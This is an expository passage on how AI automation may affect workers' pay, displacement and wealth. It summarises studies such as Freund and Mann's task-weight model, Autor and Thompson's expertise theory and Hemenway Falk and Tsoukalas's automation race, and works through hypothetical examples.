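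Goldman Sachs expects far more displacement in future. Its economists found that each 1% rise in productivity due to technology went with cumulative job losses of up to 0.6% of workers. The bank's main forecast is that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, which at that rate would displace up to 9% of workers, or one in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). This assumes that a very large productivity gain has the same effect per percentage point as the smaller gains of the past. It also counts everyone who would have to leave a job during the transition, many of whom would soon find another. *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (Goldman Sachs, 2026), published in April, estimated that AI had so far raised the unemployment rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

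Companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs, so the next recession could bring many of these losses at once. That would be an especially bad time for them, because people displaced by technology searched much longer for work in past recessions.

### Who can absorb the loss

The same layoff can be a nuisance for one person and a disaster for another. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, built an index of how well workers in 356 occupations could cope. It has four components, put on a common scale:

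- **Savings.** Someone with money in the bank can wait for a job that suits her, while someone without it may have to take the first offer.
- **Transferable skills.** The measure gives more weight to skills that growing occupations need.
- **Local density.** Cities have more employers within reach.
- **Age.** An occupation scores lower if many of its workers are 55 or over, because older people retrain, move or change occupation less often.

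They then compared the index with each occupation's exposure to AI. The most exposed quarter of occupations employs 37.1 million Americans. Of these workers, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software developers, lawyers and financial managers. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. About 86% of this group are women, and most are clerical and administrative workers, such as office clerks, secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks. The group is concentrated in smaller cities, especially college towns and state capitals.

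The index scores occupations, so a 30-year-old network engineer in San Francisco gets the same score as a 56-year-old network engineer who has spent a whole career at one small firm. It also draws on evidence from local layoffs, after which most similar jobs elsewhere still existed. If AI affects secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks all at once, a secretary's most transferable skills may lead only to jobs that are disappearing too, though her savings would still help her.

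So far, official figures don't show clerical workers having more trouble finding work. Of the long-serving workers displaced from sales and office jobs between 2023 and 2025, 69% were working again in January 2026, compared with 65% of managers and professionals, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the sales and office group includes many people who aren't clerks, and the figures don't show whether the new jobs paid as well as the old ones.

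### Ten years at 30 and at 55

The evidence on age is mixed. In the published version of the Pennsylvania study, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan's *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), losses depended only slightly on age and sex. But most of the workers were in their thirties and forties, so the study provides little evidence about 55-year-olds. In Mei and Rindels's study, workers who were younger, college-educated or living in cities lost about half as much over ten years as other workers displaced by technology.

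Finding any job is harder later in life. In January 2026, 73% of long-serving displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had a job again, compared with 57% of those aged 55 to 64. Some of the older group had chosen to retire, but many people retire after a layoff because they can't find work.

Suppose a translation agency dismisses Ida, who is 30, and Paul, who is 55. Both earn €40,000 a year and would have had no pay rises if they had stayed. After six months, Ida finds a job at €36,000, and from the sixth year she earns €38,000. Paul takes a year to find an office job at €34,000 and stays there until he is 65. These figures are hypothetical.

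| Earnings lost (hypothetical) | Ida, 30 | Paul, 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | €22,000 | €40,000 |
| Years 2 to 5 | €16,000 | €24,000 |
| Years 6 to 10 | €10,000 | €30,000 |
| Total | €48,000 | €94,000 |

Ida loses 12% of the €400,000 she would have earned over the decade, and Paul loses nearly 24%. If Paul stops working two years early, he loses his whole old salary in those years instead of €6,000 a year, and his total loss rises to €162,000. How long an older worker stays in work can therefore matter more than what the new job pays.

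The ten-year limit makes Ida's loss look smaller compared with Paul's. His losses end at 65, when he would have stopped earning anyway, but she will still have 25 years of work ahead after the ten years. If her pay stays €2,000 below what it would have been, she loses another €50,000, bringing her total to €98,000, slightly more than Paul's would be if he worked to 65. Losing a job early in life can also affect more than pay. Mei and Rindels found that people displaced by technology between the ages of 25 and 35 bought homes later and built up less wealth.

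## Why two workers in the same occupation can gain and lose

Most people whose tasks AI takes over have so far kept their jobs, but their pay can still change. Marta and Jonas, the two translators in the earlier example, worked in the same office and got the same software, but their pay moved in opposite directions because they differed in how good they were at the tasks the software took over and at the tasks it left. Their occupation's exposure to AI can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both.

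Weavers went through a similar change in the nineteenth century. The economic historian James Bessen used the records of a Massachusetts textile company to list 17 tasks in weaving. A weaver at a handloom did 14 of them. By 1883, a weaver at a power loom did only seven regularly and two more occasionally, and much of the job had become fixing faults and looking after several looms at once. People still worked as weavers, but skill at throwing the shuttle no longer gave them an advantage.

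### How automating one task changes the weight of the others

Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, call this process job transformation and work out how it affects each person's pay. In their model an occupation is a bundle of tasks, each with a weight equal to the share of working time that people in the occupation spend on it. Everyone in the occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't do, including those they are bad at. An economist who is much better at statistics than at answering emails still has to answer the emails.

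Each worker has a separate skill for every task. People choose the occupation that offers them the best mix of pay and personal preference, so those who are good with records tend to end up in jobs with a lot of records. Their pay is then

log wage = base level of the occupation + sum over tasks of (weight of the task × worker's skill at it) + random variation

The base level is the same for everyone in the occupation. It depends on the price of what the occupation produces and on how good its machines are.

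When a machine takes over a task, the weight of that task falls to zero, and the other weights rise in proportion until they add up to 1 again. Freund and Mann give the example of an occupation with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If a machine takes over the task with weight 0.2, each of the others is divided by 0.8, which gives 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. The effect on one person's pay is

change in log wage = change in base level + weight of the automated task × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

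where the average uses the new weights. The last part is negative for someone who was better at the automated task than at the rest of the job, and positive for someone who was worse at it. If every occupation consisted of a single task, this part would vanish and everyone who stayed would gain or lose equally. Most earlier models of automation leave it out, because economists can't observe how good each worker is at each task.

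### Two office workers

Suppose Vera and Tom have the same office job, processing records, dealing with clients and coordinating schedules. Vera is quick and accurate with records but awkward on the phone, and Tom is the reverse. The hypothetical euro figures for each task show what each of them could earn by doing only that task all year. Then AI takes over the records completely.

| Hypothetical example | Weight before | Weight after | Vera | Tom |
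|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processing records | 0.40 | 0 | €60,000 | €30,000 |
| Dealing with clients | 0.40 | 0.67 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Coordinating schedules | 0.20 | 0.33 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| **Pay before** | | | €41,900 | €41,900 |
| **Pay after** | | | €33,000 | €52,400 |

Because the wage equation is in logs, pay is a weighted geometric average, which multiplies values instead of adding them. Vera's pay falls from 60,000^0.4 × 30,000^0.4 × 40,000^0.2, or about €41,900, to 30,000^0.67 × 40,000^0.33, or about €33,000. She loses 21% and Tom gains 25%, while average pay in the office rises 2%.

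The example holds the base level fixed. If the software also made the office more productive and raised the base level by 10%, Vera would earn €36,300. The base level would have to rise by 27% for her to break even.

She could look for another job. Suppose her next best option was at an insurance office, where the work was split evenly between keeping records and dealing with clients, and paid 5% less than her own employer would for the same skills. That job would have paid her €40,300 before the office adopted the same software. Now it consists entirely of dealing with clients and would pay her €28,500, so she stays where she is. Her rent, the gap between her job and her next best option, has grown from €1,600 to €4,500, although she is €8,900 a year worse off. Freund and Mann describe workers like her as trapped, because the jobs that suited them best all change in the same way.

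Leila earns €38,000 a year selling kitchens. She is as good as Tom with clients and at coordinating, but so slow with records that she could have earned only €15,000 a year doing only that work. The office would have paid her €31,800 before the change and would now pay her €52,400. If many people like Leila apply, the price of the office's services falls, which lowers the base level of pay for everyone who works there, including Tom.

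### What the model projects for generative AI

To apply this to real people, Freund and Mann infer how good each person is at each kind of task from their pay and career choices. For example, software engineers write code, while economists write both code and papers. If someone has worked as both, her pay as an engineer indicates how well she codes, and her pay as an economist then indicates how well she writes. If she has only been an economist, that suggests she isn't so good at coding that she would have earned more as an engineer.

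The data come from a survey that followed 6,033 Americans from 1979 to 2018. Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 task descriptions from O\*NET into 38 groups and had a language model estimate how much time people in each of 93 occupational groups spend on each task group. They assumed that AI takes over the share of each task group that other researchers had rated as fully automatable, and that the machines are only just good enough to be worth using everywhere. Their "if-then" analysis projects how pay would change if AI automated these tasks. It does not measure any effects AI has already had.

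On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain and workers in highly exposed ones lose. At low exposure, AI mostly removes tasks that people weren't chosen for, which leaves them more time for what they do best. At high exposure, it takes over the tasks that brought them into the occupation. When Freund and Mann hold the weight of each task in a job fixed, the gain at moderate exposure disappears.

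Across the pay scale, average pay changes by a few per cent at most, but the projected changes for individuals run to tens of per cent in both directions. These individual changes vary most in the most exposed occupations, where the biggest winners are people who stay and whose strengths lie outside the automated tasks. It is less clear who loses most, because one chart in Freund and Mann's June 2026 presentation shows the biggest losses among people who stay in highly exposed occupations, while a version in the extra slides shows them among people who leave.

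The return to a skill is the extra pay that goes with having more of it. In the projection, this return rises for social skills and for manual skills that are hard to reduce to a routine, and falls for analytical skills. The return to social skills had already risen after 2000, both in the model and in the real labour market. Because analytical skills are more common among high earners, low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

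A separate projection, *Will AI Make Workers Better Off?* from the economic research institute RFBerlin, has similar results. In it, mechanics, transport workers and other manual workers tend to gain more, people who didn't finish high school make some of the largest gains, and scientific technicians and administrative workers benefit least.

Freund and Mann's 2025 version of the model assumes that AI completely automates the processing and analysis of records, and that the prices of what each occupation produces stay fixed. Average pay rose most in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the people who had been working in those occupations lost on average, counting both those who stayed and those who left. Those who were best at records tended to leave, and new people who suited the changed job raised the average. Among lawyers, those who gained were usually good at communicating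 and negotiating, not at processing documents.

A study of German workers by Dauth and colleagues (2021), cited by Freund and Mann, provides some evidence for a split like this. Workers who stayed with their firms after industrial robots arrived tended to earn more and move to more productive tasks, while those who left tended to lose. However, the firms may have kept people who would have done well anyway.

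Several of the model's simplifications make its numbers unreliable. Workers can change occupation freely, so they move far too often. In the 2025 version only 18% of workers stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63% in the survey, and the 2026 version still has too much movement. The model therefore probably overstates the gains of people like Leila. It also understates pay differences between occupations, which account for 13% of the variation in wages in the 2026 version and 30% in the data. And it ignores age, so a 55-year-old Vera has the same prospects as a 30-year-old.

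Skills also stay fixed, which is why Freund and Mann say the 2025 results apply to the first three to five years. Over a longer period, Vera might get better with clients. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let workers build skills on the job, which seems more realistic for anyone early in a career.

The most important assumption is that tasks stay bundled. If Vera's employer can have AI process the records, it may also be able to split up the remaining tasks and hire someone only to deal with clients. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) distinguishes between weak and strong bundles. AI can take a task out of a weak bundle and leave a narrower job, while in a strong bundle, doing one task helps with the others and they stay together. If dealing with clients requires knowing what is in their records, Tom's job is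 a strong bundle. Translation seems to be a weaker one, at least for agencies, which have found it easy to separate drafting from correction.

### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

In the office example, Leila could enter because records no longer kept her out. This kind of barrier is central to Autor and Thompson's (2025) explanation, in *Expertise*, of who gains from automation. They define expertise as the specialised know-how a task requires. They assume that tasks can be ranked from least to most expert, and that a worker can do every task up to her own level but none above it. For example, an experienced accountant can put files in order, but a filing assistant can't audit a company.

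If automation removes the hard tasks from a job, more people can do what is left and compete for the work, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify, employment falls and pay rises. This can happen even though the job already included the hard tasks. One explanation is that someone who could manage an hour of difficult reconciliation a day, between long stretches of routine entries, may not be able to do it all day.

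Their main example compares two occupations that computers changed in the same decades. Bookkeeping and accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables, while inventory clerks checked stock, kept records and worked out prices. Both did a lot of routine work that software could take over. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the problem-solving. For inventory clerks, scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing, which had needed training, and left the counting and stocking.

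| United States | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Stock and inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

After inflation, pay rose by 39% for the accounting clerks and fell by 13% for the inventory clerks. The inventory clerks earned more in 1980, but by 2018 the accounting clerks earned almost 50% more.

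Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. They estimated the expertise of each task from the words in its official description, counting a word as expert if it is rare and belongs to a predictable field, such as engineering or ornithology. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. An increase of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required went with an 18% rise in its pay, as they report in the essay *Beyond Job Displacement*, and with a fall in employment.

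The number of tasks mattered separately. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid better, while those that lost tasks shrank. So an occupation could lose hard tasks, and some of its pay as a result, without losing employment.

Employment of accounting clerks may also have fallen because software let each clerk do so much more that companies needed fewer of them. Autor and Thompson accept that this is plausible, although it doesn't happen in their model, where demand for an occupation's work grows strongly when the work gets cheaper. This explanation would not, by itself, account for the rise in clerks' pay.

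The order in which tasks disappear can also matter. In Autor and Thompson's account, Amazon's inventory systems first took over most of the thinking in warehouse work. An undercover worker there said in 2013, "We are machines, we are robots." Amazon now plans to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, which would remove much of the simple work too. The remaining jobs could become more technical and better paid, but there would be fewer of them, and they may not go to the people who now pick the orders.

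The same problem affects the 39% rise in accounting clerks' pay. Few of the clerks of 1980 were still in the job in 2018, and there were half a million fewer posts. Clerks who were good at routine entries but poor at solving problems probably had to leave, which raised the average pay of those who remained. So the rise doesn't show what a clerk of 1980 could have expected to gain. Similarly, weaving survived as an occupation, but factories quickly ruined the English handloom weavers who worked in their own small workshops.

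Autor and Thompson also point out that the same task can be hard in one job and easy in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a valued skill for an editorial assistant, so proofreading software frees the professor's time and takes away part of what the assistant is paid for. A task's difficulty can also differ within an occupation, as basic coding is routine for a senior software engineer but a specialised skill for a junior one.

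Under this theory, if AI writes the draft and correcting it takes less skill than translating, more people can do the job, and translators' pay should fall as inventory clerks' pay did. But the translator in the Financial Times article found correcting a draft harder than translating. If that is generally true, the job still needs the same expertise, and pay has probably fallen for another reason, such as agencies buying fewer hours of work per text or hiring people who correct badly. Either way, translators may also lose standing, because many more people can offer translations with AI's help.

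Early evidence since ChatGPT's release partly supports the theory. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) describes a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026). Advertised pay rose where automation raised the expertise a job required. It didn't rise where automation lowered the requirement, but the theory predicts that it should fall there.

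### Why helping weaker workers may not narrow pay gaps

Several studies have found that AI helps less skilled or less experienced workers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents. Lichtinger reports in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that less experienced agents resolved 30% more issues per hour with AI, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their quality fell slightly. A plausible reason is that the software suggests what a good agent would say, which experienced agents already know.

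Lichtinger, an economist at Harvard, lists experiments that found similar results in other kinds of work. ChatGPT improved the quality of professionals' writing by 0.45 standard deviations, and by more for those who had scored low without it. Among consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI raised the quality of work by about 43% for the weaker half and 17% for the stronger half. In an experiment on business problems, AI closed about 75% of the performance gap between people with and without education beyond high school.

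These gains depend on giving AI work it can do. In the experiment with consultants, AI also made people less accurate on tasks beyond its abilities. A weak worker who can't tell when AI's answer is wrong may therefore gain less in an ordinary week than in an experiment.

A smaller performance gap also has no fixed effect on pay. Suppose a new support agent resolves two issues an hour and a veteran resolves three. With AI, the new agent resolves 2.6 and the veteran 3.1, so the veteran's lead shrinks from 50% to 19%. If the firm pays €8 per issue, both gain and the pay gap shrinks, because the new agent's hourly pay rises from €16 to €20.80 and the veteran's from €24 to €24.80.

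But many firms pay by the hour. If the firm pays everyone the same rate as before, it keeps the gain. It may decide that experience is no longer worth a large premium and cut the veteran's next pay rise, so that the gap narrows only because the veteran earns less. Or, because its two agents now resolve 5.7 issues an hour instead of five, it may stop replacing new agents who leave. Then the gap between the remaining agents is small, but a beginner who would have had a job doesn't get one.

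Lichtinger's main objection is that the experiments gave everyone the same task. In a law firm, a first-year associate drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and plans strategy. AI may help the associate draft memos more than it helps the partner and still hurt the associate, because memos are most of the associate's job and the firm can give that work to AI. An experiment that gives people an AI tool can't show whether a firm would decide it no longer needs them. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior hiring slowed in firms that adopted AI, while senior employment hardly changed.

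Differences between occupations could also grow while those within each task shrink. Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated how AI affects 923 occupations, using 19,265 task descriptions that they had language models rate. For each occupation they made two measures. One is the time AI saves, which makes each worker more productive and tends to raise pay. The other is the number of additional people who would qualify for the job with AI's help. For example, AI might let a nurse practitioner do parts of a diagnosis that used to need a doctor, or let a paralegal draft documents that used to need a lawyer. These newcomers tend to lower pay. Roughly,

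change in an occupation's pay = effect of higher productivity − effect of additional qualified workers

How strongly each side counts depends on how much more of the work customers buy when it gets cheaper.

The time savings are larger in more expert occupations. The number of newcomers also rises with expertise, but it drops sharply near the top because few people are close to qualifying for the most demanding jobs. Suppose that, out of 1,000 workers, 200 could work as accountants and 10 as surgeons. AI might raise those numbers to 260 and 11. Accountants would then share the productivity gain with many new competitors, while surgeons would keep most of it.

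In Hosseini and Lichtinger's projection, pay rises sharply at the top of the pay scale. Workers in the upper middle become much more productive, but their skills also become considerably less scarce. Pay at the bottom rises a little, even though AI saves little time there, because some people move up and leave fewer to do the low-paid jobs. Easier entry would by itself narrow the pay gap between occupations, but the gap widens overall because higher productivity has a larger effect in the opposite direction.

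Freund and Mann project the opposite, with low earners gaining slightly more than high earners. The results probably differ partly because the models make different assumptions about how good AI is. Freund and Mann assume machines that are only just worth using, so productivity rises little, while in Hosseini and Lichtinger's model larger productivity gains widen the gap. The two papers also measure different things, since Hosseini and Lichtinger compare the pay of occupations while Freund and Mann follow individuals with different skills. If AI keeps improving quickly, Freund and Mann's assumption that it is barely better than people at the tasks it takes over will become less realistic.

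Both projections could also be wrong because they leave out new tasks that AI may create and rely on judgements about what AI can do, some of them made by language models. Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that their estimates of how much easier AI makes each task are hard to check.

A second version of the model adds the time and cost of retraining for another occupation. A nurse can retrain as a doctor more easily than as a lawyer, even if medicine and law require similar levels of expertise. With these costs, easier entry reduces the pay gap between occupations by about 9% in the long run, and about 80% of that reduction happens within nine years. A 58-year-old accountant may retire before most of the new competitors appear, while a 30-year-old will work alongside them for most of a career.

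## How the gains reach customers, employers and owners

Two of the four terms in the account of a person's well-being, income from ownership and the gain from cheaper goods, depend on who gets the money an employer saves by automating.

Suppose an insurance company employs 400 claims handlers at €40,000 a year each, and AI takes over all their work. The company saves €16 million a year in wages. Some of that pays the AI supplier's fee. The rest can go to customers as lower premiums or to shareholders as profit.

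How the gains are split depends largely on who has competitors. If rival insurers can buy the same system, a company that keeps its old prices will lose customers to one that cuts them. If no rival has the system, the company can leave its prices unchanged and keep most of the saving. A lone AI supplier can raise its fee until insurers are barely better off than with human handlers. Competition between suppliers pushes the fee down towards the cost of running the system. Staff get a share if a union can delay the change, or if the company still needs their help.

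| Who gets the €16 million (hypothetical) | Customers | Shareholders | AI supplier | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers compete, and so do AI suppliers | €9m | €3m | €4m | €0 |
| Only this insurer has the system | €1m | €11m | €4m | €0 |
| Only one supplier has a usable system | €2m | €1m | €13m | €0 |
| As in the first row, with a strong union | €7m | €2m | €4m | €3m |

The handlers used to earn the €16 million, so not all of it is new wealth. In the first row, if the €4 million fee just covers the cost of running the AI, customers and shareholders gain €12 million. If none of the handlers ever worked again, they would lose €16 million, less whatever their free time is worth to them. Total income rises only if the handlers together earn more than €4 million a year in other jobs.

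### What innovators have kept in the past

William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value that technological advances created in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to customers through lower prices, as competitors copied new products and methods.

If AI follows this pattern, most people will gain from it mainly as customers. But 2.2% is an average over half a century and many industries. AI suppliers might keep more because few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, or they might keep little because customers can switch between rival systems that do much the same things.

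Lower prices help everyone who buys the product, but people who spend more save more money. According to an analysis by the economist Mark Zandi, reported by CBS News, the top 10% of earners accounted for nearly half of US consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025. If AI made everything 1% cheaper, nearly half of the saving would go to them. Someone on a low income would save fewer dollars but probably a larger share of their income, because poorer people spend a larger share of what they earn.

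### Who owns the shares

Profits are much more concentrated than spending. According to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, the poorer half of American households owned 1.1% of the company shares and mutual funds that households held in the first quarter of 2026. The next 40% owned 11.6%, down from a peak of 21.2% in 2002. That leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. The richest 1% alone held $28.3 trillion, about half of the total, in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*.

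If the value of these holdings rose by $1 trillion and everyone gained in proportion to what they already owned, the poorer half would get about $11 billion, or roughly $160 per household. The top 1% would get about $500 billion, or more than $370,000 per household.

These figures understate what middle-income households own because they leave out retirement accounts such as 401(k) plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. In 2025, 59% of middle-income households owned funds, up from 46% in 2005, according to *Funds Democratize Investing in the United States* by the Investment Company Institute, the fund industry's trade body. Many holdings are small, though. In 2022, 58% of American families owned stocks in some form, but the typical holding in the bottom half was only $12,600, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (2026). Direct ownership is rarer and has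 declined. In 2025, 19% of families held individual shares, and their typical holding had risen by 83% to $30,000, according to Beren's *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (2026).

Between the Federal Reserve's 2022 and 2025 surveys, median family income rose by 7% after inflation and income inequality fell slightly (*Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025*, 2026). But the median net worth of the richest tenth rose by 31% to $3.6 million, while the youngest families became poorer (Rugaber, *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds*, 2026). So young people, who have had the most trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI, also seem to have gained least from the stock market.

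By the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% held 31.7% of US household wealth, the highest share since the Second World War. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) names rising share prices as the main reason, and CBS News credits much of the 2025 rise to investment in AI. Neither separates AI's effect from other influences on the market. According to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% in early 2000, at the peak of the internet boom. Share prices are forecasts of future profits, so some of these gains may disappear if AI suppliers keep as little as the innovators Nordhaus studied.

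*AI Adoption and Inequality* (2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper by Emma Rockall, Marina Tavares and Carlo Pizzinelli, uses a model to project AI's effects on wages and wealth. In the model, AI can narrow wage gaps because it displaces some well-paid workers, but it widens wealth gaps because high earners own more capital and AI raises the return on it. The increase in wealth inequality is especially large when firms can choose how much AI to adopt, because automating well-paid tasks saves them the most money.

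### Labour's share of income

Labour's share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, including an estimate for the self-employed. In American businesses outside farming, it was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It was above 60% at the start of the century. Most of the fall had happened by the early 2010s, so generative AI can't have caused most of it, though it may be contributing now.

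Workers' total pay can rise even when labour's share of income falls. If total income rises from 100 to 120 while labour's share falls from 60% to 55%, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 66. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, describe one way this can happen. When a service gets cheaper and customers buy much more of it, the wages of the people who provide it can rise. Higher wages give employers more reason to use machines, so labour's share falls partly because pay rose.

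### One automation and three households

Suppose the insurer has a million customers and the €16 million splits as in the first row of the table, so each customer pays €9 less a year. Nadia, one of the handlers, has no shares and now works elsewhere for €34,000. She also misses her old colleagues, a loss she values at €2,000 a year. Oskar, a plumber, has a policy with the insurer. The Bergs have a policy too, and they own 0.01% of the insurer's shares.

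| Change per year (hypothetical) | Nadia | Oskar | The Bergs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour income | −€6,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Ownership and transfers | €0 | €0 | +€300 |
| Cheaper goods | +€9 | +€9 | +€9 |
| Non-monetary value of work | −€2,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Total | −€7,991 | +€9 | +€309 |

Oskar will hardly notice his gain, but he could get many more like it if other industries automate too. Nadia would also get those price cuts, but she would need nearly 900 of them to break even.

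If the insurer's share price jumps when it announces the change, the Bergs' shares may immediately be worth several thousand euros more. That increase and the €300 a year are the same gain and should not be added together, because investors are paying now for the extra profit they expect later.

### How total income can rise while some wages fall

Carpena and Galle's model, which also produced the RFBerlin projection of pay by occupation, tracks what happens to wages when machines improve in one occupation. Three things matter in it: how easily machines replace workers (σ), how much more customers buy when the price falls (ψ), and how easily workers move to other occupations (κ). In the simplest version,

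change in log relative wage = (σ − ψ) / (κ + σ − 1) × change in log relative cost

where both changes compare the affected occupation with another one.

A fall in cost lowers the occupation's relative wage if σ is larger than ψ, because replacement outweighs the extra demand, and raises it if ψ is larger. In Carpena and Galle's illustration, where σ = 1.95, ψ = 1.34 and κ = 2.9, a 10% fall in relative cost lowers the relative wage by about 1.7%. If workers hardly ever moved (κ = 1), it would fall by about 3.3%. The fall is smaller when workers can leave easily because some of the pressure on wages spreads to other occupations.

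Workers whose wages fall relative to others' can still buy more than before, because the whole economy has become richer. Their real wages fall when machines readily replace them and the wider economy gains little. In one simulation, machines become 10% more productive in an occupation that accounts for a tenth of spending. Workers in that occupation lose real pay once σ reaches about 2, while those in other occupations gain.

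Carpena and Galle project that today's language models will raise real income by 8.7% in total and real wages in every occupation, because the models are useful in so many occupations that the general gain outweighs the local losses. But even when an occupation's average wage rises, some of its workers can lose, like Vera, the office worker whose best skill AI took over. About half of the 8.7% comes from more people working and from longer hours, which leave people with less free time. The size of the productivity gain is also uncertain, since Carpena and Galle extrapolate it from an experiment with management consultants.

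The model can't be used to study profits because it assumes perfect competition, under which no insurer or AI supplier could keep a lasting profit.

### A race that can also hurt owners

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a model of an automation race to argue that competition can push firms to automate more than is good even for their own shareholders, because workers are also customers.

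Suppose a firm pays a worker €100 for a task that AI can do for €30, so automating it saves €70. The displaced worker replaces €30 of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. She would have spent half of the other €70 on her former industry's products, so the industry loses €35 in sales. But if seven equal firms share the market, the firm that automated the task loses only €5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other €30.

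Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, so each further task costs more to automate. A firm acting alone keeps automating until the next task would cost more than €65, which is the €70 saving minus its own €5 of lost sales. If all seven firms decided together, they would stop at €35. With the values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use in their charts, each firm acting alone automates 65% of its tasks, compared with 35% if the firms decided together.

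In this example, the race raises profits above their pre-AI level by 1.6% of the original wage bill, compared with 6.1% if the firms had held back together. Workers' total income falls by 45.5% instead of 24.5%. If each automated task cost the industry about €38 in sales instead of €35, owners would be worse off than before AI.

Firms can't easily solve this by promising each other to hold back, because each one gains by automating regardless of what the others do. A monopolist would lose all of the €35 itself and stop automating at 35%, so more competition makes the problem worse. But customers need competition to get lower prices.

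The result holds only if displaced workers do not recover their full income. If they all found equally good jobs, the gap would disappear, and if they found better ones, firms would automate too little. The workers must also have spent a lot on their former industry's products, but a claims handler probably spends little on home insurance. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that treating one industry alone understates the problem, because layoffs reduce spending in other industries too. But the model leaves out governments and central banks, which would respond to a general fall in spending.

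In the model's basic version, owners spend nothing on the industry's products. The gap narrows if they do. The model also adds up wages and profits in money terms, so it leaves out what customers gain when prices fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this understates the benefits when AI raises output.

There is little evidence that such a race has started, though the risk is worth watching. The sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that displacement hasn't reached the necessary scale. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted enterprise AI.

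### Gains that could pay for the losses

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test for changes that help some people and hurt others. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, even if no compensation is paid.

The insurer's automation passes the test easily, because customers and shareholders gain €12 million while the 400 handlers lose about €8,000 a year each, or €3.2 million in total. Even if each handler spent six months without pay in the first year and lost €25,000, the total loss would be €10 million, still less than the gain. Customers could cover the €3.2 million by giving up €3.20 each, which would leave Oskar with €5.80 of his €9.

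In practice, Oskar keeps the €9 and Nadia gets whatever redundancy pay and benefits the law provides. Whether her loss is repaid depends on politics, not on the size of the gain. If most of the gain goes to customers, a tax on AI suppliers' profits will reach only a small part of it, so compensation would have to come from broader taxes that people like Oskar also pay. Even the tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose could leave workers with nothing, because a government could return the revenue to the firms.

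It is also hard to decide whom to pay, because the insurer has a list of the people it dismissed but nobody can identify the graduates it would have hired.

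## What unemployment does to a person apart from the lost pay

Nadia, the claims handler in the last example, found another job, and her only non-monetary loss was missing her old colleagues, valued at €2,000 a year. Someone who finds no new job also loses the routine, companionship and status that a job provides. Psychologists have studied these losses since the 1930s, and economists have more recently tried to separate them from the loss of income.

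### Marienthal and what a job supplies

The only large employer in the Austrian village of Marienthal, a textile factory, closed during the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and two colleagues studied the people who had lost their jobs. The villagers suddenly had plenty of free time, which the researchers called a "tragic gift" because people wasted their days and grew more unhappy.

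Jahoda later turned these observations into a theory, which Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023) summarise in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*. People take a job to earn money, but it also supplies five things they weren't looking for. Working hours divide up the day and the week. Colleagues provide regular contact with people outside the family. The work is useful to somebody, which gives a sense of shared purpose. Having a job gives a person status in the eyes of others. It also keeps people active, which Jahoda thought most wouldn't manage without goals set by someone else.

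Jahoda believed that people need five things besides pay that jobs usually provide to stay mentally healthy: a timetable, contact with people outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. She thought hobbies and volunteering rarely supply enough of them. Jobs differ in how much they supply, though. A freelance translator who works alone at home gets less company and less of a timetable from her job than an office clerk does, so she has less of both to lose.

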